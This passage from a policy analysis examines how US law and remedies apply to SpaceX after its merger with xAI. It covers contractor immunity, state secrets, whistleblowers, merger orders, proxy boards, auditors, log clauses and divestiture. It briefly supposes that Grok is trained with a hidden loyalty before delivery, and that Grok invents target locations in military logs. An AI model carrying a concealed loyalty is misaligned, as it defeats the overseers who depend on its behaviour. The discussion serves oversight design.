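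The defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Court ruled that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

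- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met those specifications;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that someone in the government chose the design, perhaps accepting a danger in exchange for better performance, and that a jury should not second-guess that choice. In the Court's example, the defense does not apply if an officer orders standard helicopters by model number, because nobody in the government has really chosen the hatch's design.

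An ordinary commercial version of Grok seems comparable to that standard helicopter. The Pentagon may have specified response times and security settings, but it did not specify how the model, with its billions of learned numbers, would respond to a blurred satellite image. SpaceX would have a stronger defense if the harm came from a particular change the Pentagon had asked for, such as removing certain refusals. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a phrase like "minimal refusal rates", which appeared in a disputed OpenAI contract document, is reasonably precise.

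The warning requirement could help oversight because it rewards a supplier for telling the Pentagon in writing about known dangers. But it does not require the supplier to look for others, and the warning may be classified.

A related doctrine protects suppliers more broadly. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which carried the computerized Aegis air defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the families' claims against both the government and the makers of Aegis because the harm came from combat. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), another appeals court extended this protection to contractors who worked under military command in Iraq. The Supreme Court considered the limits of the protection in *Hencely v. Fluor*, argued in November 2025,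 and its decision may affect how far the older cases still apply.

*Koohi* is the closest precedent for an AI targeting error. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' relatives. But the system's makers paid none of it, and no trial examined whether their design had contributed to the mistake.

### State secrets

A family with a valid claim could still lose because the state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets.

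If the government's secrecy claim succeeds, the case continues without the secret evidence where possible. The court dismisses the case if the plaintiff needs that evidence to prove it, the company needs it for its defense, or a trial would risk exposing the secret. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned the flights on which the CIA sent them abroad for torture. The appeals court ended the case by six votes to five, so a private company avoided trial because of a government secret.

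Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, though SpaceX could ask it to do so. The privilege covers particular information rather than a whole company, and it would be hard to use for something as visible as a gas turbine. In June the Justice Department relied instead on its power over enforcement, and described Grok's military use in a public filing. That filing makes it a little harder for the government to argue later that the same use is too secret to discuss.

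Judges rarely check whether state secrets claims are justified, and *Reynolds* shows the danger of that. The case concerned a bomber that crashed in 1948 while testing secret electronics. When the accident report became public about half a century later, it contained little about the electronics and a good deal about poor maintenance.

### Investors' suits

Investors can sue over AI more easily than injured people can, but mostly when a company misleads them about its AI. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for a materially false statement in its registration documents, even if it did not intend to deceive. For most later statements, investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their losses.

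Suits over how directors manage a danger are harder to win. SpaceX's ownership threshold, described earlier, prevents nearly everyone from suing on the company's behalf. Under a 2025 Texas law, an investor who met the threshold would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A board that carelessly let Grok control satellites would therefore probably not be held liable in such a suit.

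Delaware, which SpaceX left in 2024, is somewhat stricter. Its courts can hold directors liable for failing in bad faith to monitor a central safety risk. Boeing's directors settled such a claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the passengers' families, who had to bring their own suits.

| Doctrine | Who can use it | Use in AI cases |
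|---|---|---|
| Contractor defense (*Boyle*) | The supplier | Apparently none involving a frontier model |
| Combat protection (*Koohi*) | The government and its suppliers | An automated air defense system, but apparently no frontier model |
| State secrets privilege | The government | Electronic surveillance, but apparently no frontier model |
| Securities claims | Investors and the SEC | Yes, over false claims about AI |

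The law on AI harm is most developed for people who lost money on a company's shares. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

### Project Meridian

Musk also helps lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of weapons, and SpaceX holds defense contracts. SpaceX could gain business if the study recommends weapons that depend on satellites or frequent launches. The Pentagon says that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, applies safeguards.

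The ethics rules that bind Musk depend on his formal status, which his appointment letter or agreement should state.

| Status | Main rule | What it would mean for Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Special government employee, who works no more than 130 days a year | A criminal law bars work on matters that affect the employee's own finances, unless officials grant a waiver | He would need a waiver or would have to stay out of specific matters affecting SpaceX |
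| Representative of an industry on an advisory committee | The committee needs balanced membership; the criminal law mostly does not apply | He could openly argue for SpaceX's interests |
| Consultant to MITRE or another contractor | Contract terms and procurement rules on conflicts | Any penalty would fall mainly under the contract |

The White House said Musk was a special government employee when he worked on cutting federal spending in 2025, but that appointment does not determine his status in a new role.

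Even the criminal law has a large gap, because it covers "particular matters", such as a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, but not broad policy. It would cover a comparison of launch companies but might not cover a discussion of whether the United States needs more weapons in space. A single meeting of a study can include both, so a reviewer would want the agendas and attendance lists as well as any waiver.

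Research centers like MITRE's have to work objectively and disclose conflicts to the agency that funds them. They can keep a participant away from certain documents or have independent experts check the recommendations. The usual safeguards work poorly for SpaceX. The Pentagon can bar a company from competing for work that it helped to define, but it can hardly bar SpaceX from launches when no other company could replace it. A company can also keep its advisers from sharing information with its sales staff, but that fails when the adviser also runs the company, as Musk does.

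There is still a sensible reason to involve him. SpaceX has cut launch costs more than any government program has, and a study without people who build rockets might recommend something impractical. The Pentagon could get their knowledge by calling him as a witness, without having him help lead the study.

### Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has the broadest power to investigate harm but is the least able to punish those responsible. A committee can demand documents and testimony on any subject on which Congress could legislate, and trade secrets are not a legal excuse for refusing.

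Democrats, who could only send SpaceX letters in 2026, gain the power to issue subpoenas in January 2027. If SpaceX defies a subpoena, a chamber can hold it in contempt and refer the matter to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. The Senate has a better option against a private company, since a 1978 law lets it ask a federal court to enforce its subpoena. Either chamber can also hold up money that SpaceX wants. A new law to regulate the company would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

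The SEC gained much more power over SpaceX when the company sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX now has to publish regular accounts and describe its main risks, and the SEC can demand records if it suspects these disclosures are misleading. Unlike shareholders, the SEC can also ask a court to bar Musk from running a listed company. In 2018 it accused him of misleading Tesla's investors about a plan to take the company private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive.

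However, this power concerns investors. If SpaceX accurately told them that Grok might cause a satellite collision, it would meet its duty to disclose the risk without making a collision less likely.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair or deceptive practices. Its authority covers X, the public version of Grok and probably most of Starlink's home internet business, but is poorly suited to overseeing sales to armies. The commission can order a company to answer questions even when it does not suspect a violation. It used this power in September 2025 to question xAI and six other companies for a study of how AI companions affect children.

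The FTC may already have some oversight of SpaceX through X. In 2022, before Musk bought the social network, it paid $150 million for using people's security information to sell advertising and accepted a 20-year order that requires regular outside assessments of its privacy and security program. Unless the commission has since changed the order, this part of SpaceX must let outsiders assess it and can be fined if it breaks the terms. The assessments could cover how X protects the personal data that Grok uses, but they do not cover whether an AI model is safe.

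The elections do not change who runs the SEC or the FTC. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, and neither agency is likely to pursue a company the White House wants to protect. Congress can question the agencies' leaders in public and change their budgets, but it cannot order them to bring a case.

### Employees with security clearances

Some harms will become known only if an employee reports them. Suppose an engineer with a clearance sees military logs in which Grok repeatedly invents target locations, and her managers do nothing. She could lawfully tell several people, but telling the wrong person could end her career or send her to prison.

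| Channel | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general, GAO or members of Congress | Employees of defense contractors | Protection may not cover other transaction agreements |
| An intelligence agency's inspector general | Employees and contractors of that agency | Agency leaders can delay the report to Congress |
| California's attorney general or federal authorities | AI safety staff covered by the state's SB 53 | The risk must be catastrophic |
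| The SEC | Anyone who knows of a securities violation | Unsuitable for classified details |

The law for defense contractors protects employees who report serious mismanagement, lawbreaking or a specific danger to public safety. An employee fired for such a report can complain to the inspector general and later go to court. But the law refers to contracts and grants, and a company could argue that the AI agreements of July 2025 are neither. It also excludes work for intelligence agencies, which has separate rules.

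Under those rules, a contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump and Ukraine past that deadline, and Congress received it only after the inspector general told the committees it existed.

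None of these laws lets an employee send classified information through ordinary email or to someone without clearance. Giving it to a journalist can be a crime even if it reveals wrongdoing. The employee can usually start by saying, in unclassified terms, that she has a safety concern about a classified AI system and needs a secure way to report it.

Retaliation can also be hard to prove when it affects a whistleblower's security clearance or access to a program. If she loses either, SpaceX may have no work for her. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that outside bodies generally cannot second-guess the government's decision to deny someone a clearance. Later laws forbid using clearances to punish whistleblowers, but mostly leave remedies to officials inside the government.

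What a report of harm achieves depends on who receives it. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, declined to investigate the limits on satellite service in Ukraine. The majority on a congressional committee could issue a subpoena based on a report.

### Whether defense companies already face stricter law

SpaceX could reply that it faces more legal risk than a company that sells only software. It is a crime to lie to a federal agency, to share rocket designs without permission or to defraud the Pentagon. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, and an employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and receive up to 30% of the money. The SEC also oversees listed companies.

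There is good evidence that the government can enforce these laws even against a company it depends on. In October 2024 Raytheon, which makes Patriot air defense systems, agreed to pay more than $950 million over inflated prices, bribery in Qatar and export violations. The Pentagon depended on Raytheon, but the government still brought the case and made the company accept an independent monitor for three years. A software company with no government business would not have faced most of those charges.

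But the federal government has to enforce most of these laws, and it is also SpaceX's customer. Prosecutors may be willing to punish a supplier that cheats the Pentagon, but they have less reason to act when the supplier harms other people while giving the Pentagon what it wants. In Southaven, they tried to end the case. The Justice Department can even take over a whistleblower's fraud suit and usually get it dismissed.

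The laws also mostly punish dishonesty, bribery and careless handling of secrets. If SpaceX told the Pentagon that a targeting model was unreliable and the Pentagon bought it anyway, the company might not have broken any of these laws.

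## Choosing remedies

Most of those laws apply only after something has gone wrong. The US government has also set conditions in advance on defense companies that it could not easily replace, usually when two of them merged. The closest precedents come from the rocket industry, and SpaceX criticized one of them in 2006, before it had put a satellite into orbit.

### Merger orders in the rocket industry

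In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin agreed to combine their launch businesses in a joint company, United Launch Alliance (ULA). Both also built satellites, so ULA could offer its parents better terms than it offered rival satellite makers, or tell its parents what those rivals were planning.

The FTC allowed the deal under a consent order, a settlement that binds the companies like a law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) set three main conditions:

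- ULA had to offer launches to every satellite maker on equal terms, with a separate support team for each bidder.
- ULA had to keep rivals' secrets from its parents behind an information barrier, or firewall, with its own premises, badges and computer networks.
- The defense secretary had to appoint a compliance officer, who could interview staff on three days' notice, copy documents, inspect computer systems and enter buildings.

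A compliance officer with these powers would fill a large gap at SpaceX, where no current law or promise lets an AI auditor interview staff and see full logs. But the ULA officer could use those powers only to enforce the order, which was about fair competition. The officer needed the Air Force secretary's permission to have more than ten professional staff, and the companies could withhold classified information if the officer lacked the right clearance.

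The ULA firewall would be harder to copy at SpaceX. Boeing and Lockheed executives on ULA's board could see rivals' information only if they had no management role in the satellite business. Musk manages both the Grok and satellite teams at SpaceX, so a firewall between them would not stop him from questioning both. An effective order would have to withhold some information about SpaceX from Musk, its chief executive.

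In 2018 the FTC used a similar order when Northrop Grumman, a missile maker, bought Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion. Orbital ATK was one of two main American suppliers of the solid rocket motors that propel missiles. Northrop had to supply competitors without discrimination, protect their secrets and accept a compliance officer from the Pentagon. The FTC (2018) said its competition staff usually disfavor conditions on a merged company's behavior, but accepted them here partly because the defense industry has a single buyer.

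Lockheed Martin asked for the same treatment when it tried to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, the other main supplier, for $4.4 billion. Instead, the FTC (2022) sued to block the purchase and said no remedy would be sufficient. It argued that Lockheed could give rivals worse motors or slower schedules and direct Aerojet's research money toward its own missiles. Lockheed abandoned the purchase the next month.

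The point about research money also applies to AI. A compliance officer can compare the prices that two customers pay, but would struggle to show that SpaceX assigned less capable engineers to a rival's project or gave its own safety team too little computing power.

### Whether the orders worked

The evidence is thin for ULA and mostly discouraging for Northrop. The ULA order left the launch monopoly in place. It covered only harms that the FTC could address without losing the venture's national security benefits, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Lockheed Martin Corporation, The Boeing Company*. SpaceX objected in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) that the order would not preserve competition. ULA's monopoly on large military launches lasted until the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in 2015. The order expired in 2017.

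Northrop's order was tested early, when Northrop and Boeing were competing to build the next US intercontinental missile. Boeing withdrew in July 2019, arguing that Northrop's dominance in rocket motors gave it an insurmountable advantage. In October 2019 the FTC demanded information about whether Northrop was complying with the order (Censer, 2019, *Northrop says it has received 'civil investigative demand' from Federal Trade Commission*). Northrop, by then the only bidder, won a $13.3 billion contract in September 2020 (SpaceNews).

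Northrop denies any breach, and the FTC never publicly brought a case. Boeing may have had other reasons to withdraw. But the order was supposed to keep rivals in missile competitions, and Northrop's only rival withdrew from the biggest one.

The penalties were also small. In 2018 the maximum was $41,484 per violation:

- One violation a day for ten years: 3,650 × $41,484 = $151 million
- Share of the missile contract: $151 million ÷ $13.3 billion = 1.1%

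A duty to supply competitors can also strengthen the company it is meant to restrain. Aerojet complained that the order encouraged missile makers to choose Northrop's motors without holding a competition, according to the FTC's reply (2018). If SpaceX had to guarantee Starlink service to everyone, customers would likewise have less reason to pay for an alternative.

In 2026 Northrop asked the FTC to end the 2018 order 12 years early, arguing that eight new businesses had entered the market and that without the order it could speed up missile programs by several months (Northrop Grumman, 2026). Lockheed replied that none of the newcomers had reached full production and that Northrop was still the only supplier of some large motors, including those for the Trident nuclear missile (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed opposes Northrop bid to remove firewall on solid rocket motor business*, 2026). In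 November the FTC kept the order for large motors only (Newsroom America, *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors*, 2026). The narrower order fits the evidence fairly well, since competition has grown mainly in smaller motors.

### Whether anyone reviewed the SpaceX–xAI merger

Companies normally have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a merger as large as the one between SpaceX and xAI, but the law exempts a deal if the same person ultimately controls both companies. An unsigned analysis by Consilium Law concludes that this merger would be exempt if Musk controlled both, and SpaceX's accounts treat him as having done so.

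FTC records of later deals support the same conclusion. According to PYMNTS, they name Musk himself as the buyer of Mesh Optical Technologies. Munene's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* reports that they also name him as the seller when Tesla converted its xAI investment into SpaceX shares. Tesla's tiny stake therefore went through a merger review, while the merger of SpaceX and xAI probably did not. There is no public sign that either agency set conditions on the SpaceX-xAI merger.

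*Merger Control 2026* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agencies can investigate a merger after it closes, even if the companies did not have to report it. Its main example is the FTC's suit against Facebook, which a federal judge decided in the company's favor in November 2025.

Even a full review might have missed the oversight problem, because merger law covers competition. The stronger competition case today concerns companies that both buy from SpaceX and compete with it, such as Anthropic and rival satellite operators. An order could require SpaceX to sell them computing power and launches on fair terms and to keep their confidential information from its own teams. The order would not limit what Grok can control unless the FTC found a competition reason for such a limit.

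The enforcers also answer to SpaceX's biggest government customer or to the president. In 2016 ULA's compliance officer was the director of a Pentagon space staff, according to the U.S. Air Force. The FTC did not challenge L3Harris's 2023 purchase of Aerojet, and a source told The Intercept (2023) that the Pentagon was largely the real decision-maker. A Supreme Court decision has since left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

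Merger orders are therefore better suited to protecting SpaceX's rivals than to stopping something that SpaceX and the government both want. A private monitor could help a little. Manufacturing Dive reported that the FTC appointed a consulting firm to monitor Boeing's purchase of the parts maker Spirit AeroSystems.

### Proxy boards and special security agreements

The Pentagon already lets a foreign-owned contractor hold a US facility clearance if the contractor limits its owner's influence.

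| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | A board on which cleared outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives | At least three cleared US citizens, who vote the owner's shares |
| What the owner keeps | A voice on the board | The profits, and a say in major steps such as a sale, merger or bankruptcy |
| Access to secrets | May need special approval for the most sensitive | No extra limits |
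| Example | BAE Systems, Inc., the US arm of a British company | DRS, an American company that Italy's Finmeccanica bought in 2008 |

The government must approve the outsiders, who cannot have prior ties to the company or its owner. The outsiders also control visits and communications between the owner and the American business.

These rules apply to foreign influence, so the Pentagon could not simply extend them to Musk, an American citizen. But it could require a similar board in a contract, or Congress could require one by law. If SpaceX had to move Starshield into a separate company under a proxy board, Musk would keep the profits, but only the board could approve a change in service.

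Such a board might not have prevented the October 2026 speed cap in Ukraine, because Starshield there runs on commercial Starlink satellites. If Musk still controlled those satellites, he could slow the service without involving the Starshield company. The board would need its own satellites or control over a guaranteed share of Starlink's capacity. Even then, the board would not protect against an order from the White House.

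A proxy board could also manage the military's copy of Grok, including its updates and logs. Training is harder to separate, because the same engineers and computers produce the public and military versions. Anyone who wanted to give Grok a hidden loyalty would do it in training, before the board received the model. A board that controlled training would control most of SpaceX's AI business, leaving Musk with little except the profits.

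The method has other weaknesses. The directors are there to protect secrets rather than the public, and the business still depends on its owner for money and engineers. The method also needs competent government supervision. In 2005 the GAO found that the Pentagon could not be sure its oversight of foreign-owned contractors was sufficient, partly because its security staff lacked training and research tools.

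### Consolidated supervision

Banking law deals with a similar problem, because a bank can look safe while a sister company takes risks that could ruin the bank. In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervises the parent company and can examine its other subsidiaries. The law also limits a bank's dealings with its sister companies. Loans and similar transactions generally cannot exceed 10% of the bank's capital for any one sister company, or 20% for all of them combined.

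After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991, regulators adopted international standards for supervising banks that operate in several countries. The bank had split its business between Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands and London, and no single supervisor saw enough of it to uncover a huge fraud. Oversight of SpaceX is divided in much the same way. The Federal Aviation Administration examines its rockets, the FCC its use of radio spectrum, CAISI some of its models and the Pentagon its military contracts, but none of them is responsible for how these parts of the business affect one another.

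An AI version would need:

- a law that covers any group that controls a frontier developer;
- one lead agency with cleared staff and access to other regulators' records;
- a duty to report a new connection between a model and a physical system before switching it on;
- the power to delay that connection.

The law would also have to cover individuals. US bank holding company law applies to companies that control banks, not to individuals who do. A law copied directly from it would cover SpaceX but not Tesla, because the two companies are connected through Musk personally.

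The supervisor would need a way to check what the data centers are doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The inspector learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's data stays private. Belfield also suggests letting developers accumulate advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Being denied chips is a much stronger threat than a $1 million fine.

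Banking also shows how supervision can fail. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised the whole of AIG, an insurance group, but did not grasp the risks that one unit was taking with complex financial contracts. From 2008, the government committed $182 billion to rescuing AIG. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

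A voluntary version, which relied on the same kind of consent as the Accord, failed faster. From 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised five big investment banks that had chosen to join its program. In September 2008, after Bear Stearns had nearly failed and Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, the commission's chairman ended the program and said that "voluntary regulation does not work".

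### A standing body of cleared auditors

A permanent audit body could solve several problems that arise when a company hires an auditor for a single job. The government could give the body's staff security clearances in advance. The body could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers, so that no auditor would lose income for writing a harsh report. It could also employ both satellite engineers and AI specialists, whom a small evaluator could not afford to keep.

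Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards and could withdraw a private audit firm's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. They also want government contracts to require AI audits, with the strictest terms in areas such as health and defense. This requirement would also help auditors get security clearances.

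Britain tried something close to this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, a center in Banbury inspected the company's products. Huawei paid for the center, and staff with British security clearances ran it. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later published yearly reports. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the security risks.

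The center shows that cleared inspectors can criticize the company that pays them, but the technical work can be slow. For years, the inspectors could not fully confirm that the source code they had read matched the software running in British networks. Auditors of a classified copy of Grok would likewise have to confirm that the model weights they examined matched the ones in use.

Inspectors can also move to the companies they inspect. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the accounting oversight board, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI regulators should restrict such moves and keep test questions from anyone who might soon work for a developer.

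The auditors could issue a classified report for cleared officials and a public version for everyone else. The public would learn, for example, that the military version of Grok had failed a test of target identification, but not which sensor's data had caused the failure. GAO and inspectors general often issue both versions.

Embarrassing findings may end up only in the restricted version of an audit report. In early 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office produced a fuller edition of its annual report that it did not release to the public, although the extra material was not classified. An audit law could limit this risk by requiring the public version to state how many findings were withheld and how serious each was. Auditors should also have to state whether the public version is a fair summary.

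### Contract clauses for continuity and logs

A contract clause is the quickest remedy to adopt, because a contracting officer can add one when a contract comes up for renewal. Ordinary federal contracts already contain clauses that could serve as models. A standard disputes clause requires the supplier to keep working during a dispute, and another clause for vital services can require it to help a successor take over for up to 90 days. After a cyber incident, defense suppliers must preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days.

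Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used for its first deals with the big AI developers, do not include these clauses automatically. Negotiators would have to ask for them.

Logs need more protection, because a supplier could edit its own records after a dispute begins. One solution works as follows:

1. Each time someone changes a setting, the system records the change, the time and the account that made it.
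2. It adds a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, so that removing or altering an entry breaks the chain.
3. It immediately sends a copy to storage that the customer controls.

If the Pentagon had held such a log in October 2026, it could have seen within minutes whether SpaceX had changed the speed limit, but not who told the engineer to do it. To record that too, the contract could require the engineer to attach a written order from a named official before the system accepts any change to a military customer's service.

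These clauses impose little burden beyond storage and some delay before urgent changes. They fail if nobody enforces them, and Ukraine could not sue SpaceX over Starshield unless the US government gave it that right. A continuity clause also does not help a customer whose supplier stops service and pays the damages, so critical services need a second supplier.

### Second suppliers

The Space Force already pays for more than one launch company. In November 2026 it modified national security launch contracts with SpaceX, Blue Origin and ULA's launch subsidiary, with a combined ceiling of $985 million, according to EconoTimes' *Three Firms Receive Launch Contract Modifications With a $985 Million Ceiling* (2026). SpaceX received 28 of the 54 planned missions in the main 2025 awards, although it carries out nearly all actual launches.

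A second launch supplier with a contract is a real alternative only if it also has spare rockets, a working launch pad and satellites that fit its rockets. The Pentagon could test this by moving a mission from one company to another at short notice, and publish how long the switch took.

SpaceX is the best evidence for paying for a backup supplier, since it did more to end ULA's monopoly than the FTC's order did. But a backup can look wasteful for years. In 2011 the Pentagon canceled a second engine for the F-35 fighter, which it said would cost nearly $3 billion more to develop. Three years later, a fire in an engine of the only remaining type temporarily grounded the whole fleet.

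A second supplier also has to be independent of the company it is meant to replace. A satellite network that relies on SpaceX for launches might keep working during a dispute with SpaceX, but it could not launch replacement satellites. Two AI models that both ran in SpaceX's data centers could share a similar weakness. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a buyer to ignore one that objects to a dangerous use, as Anthropic found.

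### Forced divestiture

Divestiture means making a company sell or separate part of its business. It would restore the outside parties that integration removes, because a separate AI company would need a contract with SpaceX for access to its satellites.

The US government has broken up important infrastructure companies before. In 1934 Congress barred airlines with airmail contracts from having ties to aircraft makers, and one large group split into Boeing, United Airlines and a maker of engines and other equipment. In 1974 the Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T. The Pentagon urged the department to drop the case because the military relied on AT&T's integrated network. The breakup still took effect in 1984, and the government set up new arrangements to coordinate emergency communications among the separate companies.

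An ordinary breakup of SpaceX could leave Musk in control of both resulting companies. Companies often separate a division by giving its shares to their existing shareholders. If SpaceX did this with xAI and kept two classes of shares, Musk would hold more than 80% of the votes in both companies. They would have separate boards and accounts, but he could choose both boards. An effective order would have to make him sell one business or give up his extra votes in it.

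Finding a buyer would also be difficult. The companies most able to afford xAI are other large AI developers, and a purchase by Amazon or Google would create another integrated developer.

Even a law that orders a sale depends on the president to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by January 2025, but President Trump postponed enforcement for about a year.

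### The case against strong remedies

Northrop's petition contains the most specific claim that remedies slow defense work. If Northrop and a missile maker jointly develop a new motor, for example, the order generally requires Northrop to offer the technology to other missile makers too, so partners may prefer a supplier without that duty. Northrop has an obvious interest in making the order look burdensome, and its public petition omits the hours staff spent on compliance. Still, a delay of several months would matter during a war.

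The loss of scale would depend on where a remedy split the company. Starlink gives SpaceX's rockets a steady supply of payloads, which helps keep launches cheap. Separating the two could raise costs for everyone, including NASA and the Pentagon. Separating the AI business would lose less, because Grok does not yet depend on rockets as Starlink does. That will change if SpaceX starts putting large data centers in orbit, which is a reason to decide on a separation before then.

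A more fundamental objection is that stronger supervision gives the government more control over AI. An agency that can withhold chips or approve directors could use those powers against a company that criticizes the president. This fear is realistic because a federal court has already found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Belfield discusses going further and having the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models in a single joint project. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or a single country. But it would also leave fewer independent organizations able to refuse a harmful order.

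Courts and publicity can limit that danger. The law could require a supervisor to give written reasons for its decisions, report them to Congress and face quick appeals. It could also give supervisors fixed terms, although the Supreme Court's decision on the FTC makes it doubtful that these would protect them from dismissal. Relying on private auditors who follow public standards would also give officials less direct power than creating a licensing agency would.

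Competition with China makes any delay more harmful, since Chinese developers and space companies would not have to follow American rules. This is a strong reason to avoid a ten-year breakup case, but a weak reason to avoid log clauses or audits, which take few engineers away from training models. Some oversight would also help the United States compete, because an audit that finds weak security could stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

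### Matching remedies to gaps

The Pentagon could start with contract clauses on logs and continuity, which require no new law, and add a cleared audit requirement to the same contracts. Consolidated supervision would cover more of the company but depends on Congress. Divestiture makes sense mainly if audits find connections between Grok and critical infrastructure that SpaceX refuses to limit.

None of these remedies would compensate a family harmed by a military AI system. Congress would have to create a fund for that, as it did in 1986 for people injured by vaccines.

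| Remedy | Gap it would close | Who could impose it | Main cost | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger order with a compliance officer | No right to interviews and records; unfair treatment of rivals | The FTC or the Justice Department, through a settlement or court | Compliance work and slower joint projects | Musk can see past the firewall |
| Proxy board | The owner can change a military service alone | The Pentagon by contract, or Congress | Slower decisions and duplicate staff | SpaceX still controls the shared satellites |
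| Consolidated supervision | Nobody sees how models, satellites and sister companies connect | Congress | A large expert agency | Supervisors miss problems or do not act on them |
| Standing cleared auditors | Few independent tests of the military's models | The Pentagon by contract; Congress for a permanent body | Scarce specialists and a fee on developers | Auditors move to the companies they inspect |
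| Split public and classified reports | The public cannot learn the results | Whoever orders the audit | Time to prepare two versions | Embarrassing findings stay secret |
| Continuity and log clauses | Sudden cut-offs, and disputes over who ordered them | Contracting officers | Storage and slower changes | The government does not enforce them |
| Second suppliers | Customers cannot leave | The Pentagon, with money from Congress | Paying for spare capacity | The backup is not ready or depends on SpaceX |
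| Forced divestiture | One owner controls both the AI and the infrastructure | Courts or Congress | Years of disruption and some lost scale | Musk ends up controlling both companies |
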